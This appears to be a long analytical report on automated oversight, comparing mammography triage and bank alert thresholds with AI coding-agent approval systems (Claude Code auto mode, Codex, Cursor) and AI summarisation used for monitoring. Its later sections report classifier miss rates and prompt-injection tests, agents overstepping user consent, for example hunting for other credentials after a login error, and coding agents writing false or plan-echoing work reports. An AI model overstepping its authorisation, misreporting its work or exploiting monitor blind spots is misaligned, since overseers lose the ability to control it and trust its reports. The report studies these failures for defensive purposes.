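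Radiologists also did less work with the software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings with it and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. Radiologists in the software group found 338 cancers, against 262 in the other group.

Triage may not account for all the extra cancers detected. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, and the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the triage. Results also vary with how the AI is used. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection was only about 4% higher. It advises against pooling the trials' results because they addressed different questions.

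In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports 72.3 cancers per 1,000 scans at a score of 10, 4.7 at scores of 8 and 9, and 0.2 at scores of 1 to 7. An auditor who checked only scans scored 8 or 9 would thus find a cancer in about every 212 scans, compared with one in about 5,000 at lower scores. But this auditor would have missed 6 of the 36 cancers outside the top group. The true share missed may be higher, because the radiologists could see the scores. The trial's designers hoped this would make them less likely to recall women with low-risk scans, but it may also have led them to miss some cancers among those scans.

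### Why the rule could stay fixed

The trial limited the damage that a wrong score could do. If a woman had a low score, one radiologist still read her scan instead of two. Scans that the software failed to process got the standard reading. In the company's queue, by contrast, a session below the threshold normally gets no human reader.

The missed cancers were also found without an audit, because a cancer that screening overlooks usually grows until the woman or her doctor notices it, and in Sweden it is then recorded in a registry. This largely solves the selective labels problem, but slowly, as the main results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. When an agent copies data to the wrong server, no comparable process reveals the error later.

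The cases were stable, since all the scans came from one make of machine, one version of the software scored them, and tumours do not change in response to scoring. Even so, the makers had set up the software to put about a tenth of scans in the top group, and only 7.2% ended up there. This happened to save work, but a shift in the other direction would have sent more scans to two readers than the designers had planned for. Lång and colleagues warn that software updates could change performance, so they stored the trial's scans to test later versions on them. They also think that any clinic using such a system needs to monitor it.

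The researchers had decided beforehand that they could stop the trial if radiologists in the software group found no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the first 80,000. The radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000. Most of them were very experienced, and they did not simply follow the software. They recalled fewer than 40% of the scans it rated as the riskiest 1%, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

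An overall success might conceal a weakness in detecting one type of cancer. Fewer invasive lobular cancers were detected in the software group than in the other group (31 against 40). The difference may well be chance, but someone deciding whether to keep the rule would want to follow it up, since these tumours can be hard to see on a scan.

### US Bank and the alerts it had no staff to read

Banks have long used automated triage. US law requires them to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Monitoring software raises alerts, and investigators decide which ones justify a report.

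US Bank's software scored each transaction every month by how unusual it was for the customer, and the bank, on the vendor's advice, set the software to raise a fixed number of alerts. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on the case, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, this quota fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. The bank also used 22 rules that searched for particular warning signs, and it capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

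The bank did so because it had too few people, with only 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets in 2012. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers (some may have been counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Another rule stopped the software from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the activity was. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of only three of the monitoring rules in 2013, which found that the 90-day restriction had suppressed about 6,888 useful alerts.

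The bank had good evidence that its alerts were missing transactions that should be reported. From at least 2007, investigators examined samples of transactions that fell just short of an alert. By October 2009, they had tested 47 transactions that year, and 17 had led to a report (36%, though the officer who passed on the figures gave it as 26%). In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests put the share leading to a report over the past year at 30% to 80%, depending on the rule.

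Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank lacked the staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but in the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half did.

A new compliance officer arrived that year and ordered an end to the quota. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds set to produce about 500 alerts a month. The protocol still matched the number of alerts to the number of investigators, although it now appeared to be based on risk.

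After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined six months of transactions without the limits. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, covering transactions worth $719 million. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a far smaller share than in the tests just below the thresholds. The comparison is rough, because the review also included money transfers that the bank had never monitored. But the lower rate fits the expectation that suspicious cases become rarer further from a threshold, so results from just below it can't be applied to cases further away. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million.

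### TD Bank and the rules it left in place

TD Bank mostly left its monitoring rules unchanged as its business changed. It had taken some of them "off the shelf" from its software vendor in 2008. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank agreed to when it pleaded guilty in 2024, records no new rules and no substantive changes to existing ones from at least 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) dates the last group of new rules to between 2013 and 2015.

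In 2017, the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. Three years later it added Zelle payments to two existing rules for wire transfers. The rules flagged at least $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but a personal customer could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules would almost never flag a Zelle customer. The bank still told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle, which was true in that the software examined the payments.

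Many transactions had no score or threshold. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the monitoring software did not examine 92% of transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, because the bank had excluded most cheques, domestic electronic transfers between banks and several other types. An audit sample of any size would have missed all of these if it was drawn from what the software examined. A company that audits its agents' sessions has the same problem if some of its agents run on a platform that the monitor cannot access. To avoid this, the company has to draw its sample from a list of everything the agents did.

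Criminals, unlike tumours, look for places where monitoring is weak. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The leader of one, Da Ying Sze, had tried many financial institutions and considered TD Bank's procedures by far the most permissive.

Some of the bank's employees saw what the software missed. Sze deposited huge sums in cash at the counter, and one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". Branch staff also filed reports about the network's activity, but a manager in the investigations unit told them to stop sending reports on the same people for six months because an investigation was already open. Such reports are valuable to any triage system because they do not depend on its score.

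The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

### Fixed rules or managers' discretion?

The TD Bank case seems at first to show the danger of a fixed protocol. The software kept applying thresholds chosen for wire transfers to a service with much smaller payments, and it could not detect that they made no sense there.

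But managers did change the rules when this reduced the number of alerts, and they removed at least nine rules. In 2011 they switched off a rule for large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time, but it stayed off for more than a decade. When staff proposed updating the monitoring of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. In practice, managers would loosen the protocol but not tighten it. US Bank also changed its quota repeatedly, always by committee decision and always downwards.

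The selective labels problem helps explain why. A false positive takes an investigator's time and appears in the monthly figures, while a false negative doesn't affect the department until someone outside discovers it. FinCEN found that TD Bank's early reviews of its thresholds focused on reducing false positives and on the share of alerts that led to reports. Raising a threshold usually improves both figures, so even well-meaning managers who look only at these will tend to raise it.

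This explanation doesn't excuse US Bank, where staff measured the missed cases until managers stopped them. It doesn't excuse TD Bank either, because its executives knew about the US Bank case. After US Bank's settlement in 2018, the TD Bank officer who later took charge of compliance with the reporting law assured an internal committee that the bank tested below every threshold and would consider lowering one if the tests found enough suspicious cases. By then, the bank had effectively stopped testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

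If US Bank had set its threshold by risk and nobody could have raised it to save money, the bank would not have had a quota. But that threshold would have produced more alerts than 32 people could investigate, and a backlog can be as harmful as a high threshold. TD Bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, and the head of its global programme responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less thorough. A stricter fixed protocol would not have helped with Zelle, which required someone to write a new rule.

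The fault therefore lay mainly in how managers used their discretion, although TD Bank's outdated rules gave them more to neglect. At both banks, the people who controlled the thresholds were also under pressure to limit the cost of investigating alerts. TD Bank called its policy a "flat cost paradigm", and two of its senior compliance officers listed working within it as an achievement. A written plan can specify who may move a threshold, but that won't help much if the same person can cancel the tests that would show the threshold is wrong.

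These documents come from enforcement cases, so they are weak evidence of how often managers' discretion goes wrong. A bank whose managers lowered a threshold in time would not appear in them. Dekker raised the same objection to accident statistics. The documents do show how hard it can be to discover a bad threshold from outside the bank. US Bank's regulator had repeatedly warned the bank against limiting alerts to what its staff could handle, but found evidence of the caps only in early 2014, after assigning a new examiner who had once worked there.

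## Automating approval of an AI agent's actions

Sorting sessions for review often reveals harm only after an agent has done it. With approval, the agent first proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file, and waits until a person or another piece of software allows it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked its user to approve every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this default was deliberately cautious, but users could not leave a long task running unattended.

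The constant requests also led to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A rate this high doesn't prove that users were careless, just as it didn't for the Spanish police officers who nearly always followed their software. Planting errors and seeing whether users catch them is a better test.

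Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle option. A second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode began as a research preview and became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still switch to manual approval.

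### How auto mode decides

The agent in the earlier example is supposed to speed up a nightly data job. It starts by reading the code. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions belong to the first tier, which auto mode allows without a check. This tier also includes specific commands the user has approved in advance. Next, the agent edits a script in the project folder. Such edits make up the second tier, and auto mode normally allows them too, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Then the agent tries to upload a file to an outside server. The upload belongs to the third tier, which covers nearly everything else, so it goes to the classifier.

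The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes-or-no answer, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again in the second stage and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

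Adding the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. More than half of the full process's misses were therefore actions that the quick first stage had flagged and the more careful second stage then allowed.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of commands, because a file or web page may contain instructions that someone planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A separate program screens that material before the agent reads it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also got the explanations and results. When it got only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous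 actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, a classifier that doesn't see the results can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

### What Anthropic fixes and what users can change

The classifier follows the same template for every user. The template covers how to work out what an action really does, how to decide whether the user authorised it, and in what order to apply the rules. Anthropic inserts lists written in ordinary prose into the template, and users can edit these lists.

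One list names the servers, code repositories and services that the organisation trusts. The software company could add its contractor's server, and uploads to it would no longer count as external. Such an entry carries the same risk as the exemption discussed earlier.

The other lists contain rules for blocking and exceptions to them. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes hard denials from soft ones, which a user can lift by describing the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". Hard denials stay in force whatever the user writes. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

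Anthropic keeps revising the built-in rules. Its early account of the design described more than twenty blocking rules, and the current documentation lists more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. Users who add their own rules to the built-in lists receive these updates, while those who replace a list keep their version until they edit it. The same product can therefore run a protocol that Anthropic keeps updating or one that stays fixed between users' edits.

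When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user is prompted to approve actions again. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. This is a pre-planned adaptation, since Anthropic specified both the trigger and the change in advance, and users can't alter either limit.

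It depends on someone being there to answer. According to Anthropic's early account, the software ended an unattended session when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the agent instead carries on working after an action is blocked. The blocks then limit what the agent can do without alerting anyone that it keeps trying.

### Testing people and the classifier on the same commands

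To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

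The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the two would hardly have helped. If either could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

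People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start.

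Fatigue within the session doesn't explain why the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. The remedy depends on the cause. Showing people fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but it wouldn't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

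The result comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. The artificial setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be with their own work. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted, and if there were only a few, the 89% may depend heavily on which ones it chose. The study also counts only the dangerous commands that each side stopped. Someone who refused every request would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need to count the safe commands that each side stopped on the same tasks.

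Even so, the gap is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. The developer Simon Willison similarly accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's announcement. But the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

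Anthropic's evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose the mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes by hand. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for this kind of work. Manual sessions may therefore contain more actions that can do serious damage. The comparison also omits any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

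Two outside companies tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even when auto mode was off. Most of the protection in that test evidently came from the models themselves, so the results are little evidence of how well the classifier works.

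### Mistakes about consent

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked for. The classifier missed about 9 of them (17.3%). If the cases were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.173 × 0.827 / 52), or about 5 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 28%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 9% to 30%. The 11% miss rate in the testers' study falls inside both intervals, so the two results don't conflict.

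The true uncertainty is larger because the cases weren't a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

The classifier's 83% here can't fairly be compared with the testers' 13.6% because of the same selection. Some of the 52 cases are in the sample because a person stopped them, which at least shows that people sometimes pay attention when the work is their own. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

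In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

It is difficult for a classifier to determine how far an overseer's consent extends. Suppose the overseer tells the agent to share its results with a contractor, and the agent uploads the customer records behind those results to the contractor's server. The overseer did ask for an upload to that server, so the classifier has real evidence of consent, but it must also determine whether that consent covers customer records. If it gets this wrong, it may approve an upload the overseer never agreed to. Anthropic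 tried to fix such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every wording it tried did more harm than good.

Clearer requests may help more. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested how well several models judged 143 actions that went beyond the user's request and 84 that the user had authorised, with and without a statement of what the authorisation covered. Every model missed fewer of the unauthorised actions when it had the statement. However, the researchers derived the statements from the correct answers, so nothing was missing or wrong in them. The study didn't test incomplete statements, which a busy user would write.

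The text of a command doesn't always show whether it is dangerous, because the same command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on how each project is set up. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs a command in an isolated copy of the project and then judges what it did. They tested it on 682 tasks in which a straightforward attempt to do the job would cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks without any approval step, 14.8% with auto mode, and 10.0% when their system replaced the classifier inside Claude Code. Neither the agent nor the classifier in these tests was an Anthropic model, so the results don't measure auto mode as customers use it. They do suggest that reading the command's text more strictly wouldn't be enough, because some of the necessary information isn't in the text.

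### Automatic review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Its Auto-review mode checks only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but they went to the automated reviewer instead, which approved 713. After the 7 refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

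The reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's study, but the tests differ too much to rank the products. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer never sees harm done within the sandbox, and that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

Codex's reviewer gets more material than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the material includes the results of commands and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. Codex also handles repeated refusals differently, stopping the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

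The code editor Cursor has its own Auto-review, which is the default for new users. Its reviewer can open and search the project's files before deciding whether to allow an action. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. While building it, the developers ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually took this as a sign that their policy was unclear. When they changed the policy, they also had to relabel their test cases, because the old labels reflected the old rules.

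Whether more information helps a reviewer may depend on the kind of information. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when given more of the transcript, whereas Wu and colleagues found that evidence of a command's effects helped a great deal. An agent's explanation of why a command is safe may mislead the reviewer, while a separate record of which files the command changed lets the reviewer check what the command did.

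### How users had already weakened manual approval

Comparisons of auto mode with manual approval need to account for the many users who had stopped receiving prompts before risky commands. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

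Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The share who did something unsafe may be smaller, because clicking "don't ask again" for a harmless command is not unsafe.

OpenAI's researchers found similar habits among their colleagues, a sizable minority of whom had rules that let Codex run a very wide range of commands outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues blame the friction of constant approvals for both these rules and users' decisions to give the agent full access.

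These are discretionary adjustments to the rules. Like the managers at US Bank and TD Bank, users save time immediately by loosening the rules and see no sign of the added risk until something goes wrong. A developer has less to gain from breaking the rules than a bank manager with a budget to protect, but approval prompts interrupt the developer's own work dozens of times a day.

Auto mode reverses some of these adjustments. When a user turns it on, the software suspends the broadest allow-rules and sends the commands they cover to the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. The broad rules return when the user switches back to manual approval, so a user who leaves auto mode to be more careful may get less checking than in auto mode unless they also clean up their old rules.

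### Should people approve plans instead?

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people review plans more closely.

They probably do, but the two figures measure different things. A user who rejects a plan stays in plan mode and tells the agent what to change, so a rejection may often be an ordinary correction, such as "use the other database" or "do less". That user has read the plan but may not have noticed anything dangerous in it. To measure whether users notice danger, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with the single commands.

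There are good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than individual actions. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of a hundred, it happens before the user has grown used to clicking "approve", and it concerns what the user wants done, which they already know. The plan can also give the classifier a record of what the user has agreed to. If the plan for the nightly data job includes uploading a summary to the contractor's server, the overseer can check with the purchasing department before the work begins. An upload of customer records would then fall outside the plan, and a classifier with access to the plan would have a clearer reason to block it.

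However, an agent writes its plan before it meets any obstacles, and much of the overstepping happens in response to them. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began looking for other credentials to use. A user reviewing the plan would not have seen that step. If the plan is vague, it is also unclear what the user has consented to. A user who approves "clean up old branches" has not specified whether this includes the copies that colleagues use.

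The evidence therefore supports having people approve plans only if software still checks each action. The plan needs to specify anything that is hard to undo or affects other people, such as which data may leave the company and where it may go. The company can also require a person to approve a few kinds of action every time. Claude Code supports this with rules that always prompt the user, even in auto mode.

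Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article use similar arrangements. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, so they aren't evidence that most users are this careful.

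### What experienced users do

If people stop approving each action, they can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February before auto mode existed, examined how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

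Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, though the tester study later gave it some support.

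The interruption figures are weak evidence of oversight. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so the interruption rate would rise when they stop approving steps, even if they were no more watchful. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action.

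The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking. Many of the questions may have been unnecessary, but they gave users a chance to correct a misunderstanding before the agent acted on it. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions won't catch a misunderstanding if the resulting actions are safe.

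Watching also requires someone to be present. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. The Nuro engineer often has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when needed. He started one agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., while the classifier and the company's fixed denials checked its commands. In the morning, three proposed code changes were waiting for review.

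## Automating summaries: what the overseer is shown

Someone who returns after an agent has worked all night can't read seven hours of commands, so they start with a summary. A reviewer with 84 flagged sessions to get through in a day does the same. Whoever wrote the summary has already decided which parts of the session matter, and the overseer judges the case from those parts.

In the earlier example, an agent uploaded a file to a contractor's server. Suppose the summary reads, "The agent shared its results with an approved contractor." This is true, but it omits that the file also contained customers' bank details. The overseer would probably close the case within seconds and never learn that anything was wrong.

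If a summary contains a false claim that all tests passed, the overseer can check it by searching the log for the test run. An omission is harder to notice because there is no statement to check, and a summary that leaves out the bank details reads as smoothly as a complete one. To find the omission, the overseer needs another source for what should be there, such as the transcript or a list of required items.

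### Fixed templates and new questions

Summaries for oversight usually follow a template. At the software company, the template might have fields for the agent's task, the files it changed, the servers it contacted and any rule it broke. If the agents later start delegating work to other agents and sometimes fail to pass on the user's restrictions, the template will have no field for this, just as it had none for the contractor's new contract. Reviewers who read only summaries will struggle to see that it needs one, because the summaries leave out the evidence.

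People who read raw records can notice things they weren't looking for. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop online, one researcher first read some transcripts without a predefined scheme and noted where the agent departed from the user's request. The researcher then turned these notes into questions and applied them to all 200 transcripts. The questions included whether the agent had added a priority the user never mentioned, and whether it had forgotten a decisive fact by the time it placed the order. Someone writing a template in advance might only have asked whether the agent bought the right product.

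Seeing the details can also change what people want to know. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Daily ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as using the average price or only weekend prices. If the summary had given only a single total, the agent would have chosen the calculation for them.

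Showing overseers the raw records doesn't guarantee that they will notice problems, though. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, although all of them could see the agent's steps and screenshots.

### How hierarchical summarization works

Some harm becomes visible only across many sessions. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, in which software summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries.

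First, a language model summarizes one interaction (the input to Claude and Claude's response). The interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (small units of text or image) long, and the summary is a few hundred. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's input at once. Next, a model usually reads one user's summaries and writes a report on that user's activity. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harm and cites representative interactions.

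The model's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples. The tier the model assigns determines whether the report goes to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. If these confirm the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The instructions tell the model to flag obviously harmful use even if it isn't among the listed harms. This led the system to catch attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. A classifier trained only on listed harms could easily have missed them. The catch was probably due to the open-ended instruction rather than the second layer of summaries, since an attempt to buy explosive ingredients can be visible in a single session. Sumers and colleagues use click farms to explain the method but don't report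 catching one. Apart from known testers, the worst misuse they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They give one good example of finding unlisted harm, but they only argue that the method finds harm spread over many sessions, without giving an example.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on what the first layer keeps. Suppose an agent sends 500 customer records to the contractor in each of 40 sessions, and the company's limit is 1,000 per session. The model writing the report can add these up to 20,000 if every session summary gives the number of records, but not if the summaries only mention "a small data file". Losses also accumulate, so if each layer keeps the decisive detail 95% of the time, it survives both only about 90% of the time.

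Anthropic's staff compared a sample of interaction summaries, written by an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Comparing summaries with the originals is the right way to find omissions. However, detecting harm depends on how often summaries of harmful interactions omit the evidence, and Sumers and colleagues don't give a separate figure for those summaries.

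The user reports are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable, but reviewers opened the underlying interactions only if the report already suggested a violation, so the selective labels problem recurs one step later in the process.

### Measured errors in summaries

One well-measured distortion is overgeneralization, stating a finding more broadly than the original did. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on 4,900 summaries. In one original, the researchers reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek summarized the procedure as "a safe and effective treatment option".

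In the test, 20% of the medical abstracts contained broad conclusions of this kind. In summaries by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, the share was between 46% and 93%, depending on the model and the prompt. When models summarized full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as in summaries by human writers. Asking the models to be accurate increased overgeneralization overall. The newer models mostly overgeneralized more than the older ones, although summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts.

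An overseer could be misled in the same way if a summary replaced "the agent sent no customer data in the 12 transfers checked" with "the agent does not send customer data".

Medical studies have counted omissions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* evaluated software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Of 356 drafts, 18% accidentally left something out and 11.5% contained something invented. Few of these errors could have caused serious harm, and those that could were slightly more often inventions (9 drafts) than omissions (7). In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians also reported missing information more often than invented information, even though they could report only the omissions they noticed.

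Counting omissions properly requires a list of what should be included. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) used such lists to test 30 models on clinical decisions, which is a different task from summarizing. Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the models. During patients' initial work-up, the omission rate for necessary decisions was 33.4% and the error rate was 0.3%, so a reviewer who checked only what the models had written would have found almost nothing wrong.

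More recent models write well but still have trouble with content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of documents with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Human raters found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones, but scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale. The gaps are modest, and a company can't hire people to summarize 10,000 sessions a day. But smooth writing may make an overseer less inclined to look for what is missing.

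### When the agent writes its own report

In coding, the agent that did the work often writes the summary. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the logs and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case from their wider collection, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository.

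*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines what these reports leave out, using the same public collection of sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is necessary, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. The comparison was coarse, since it sorted all actions into six types.

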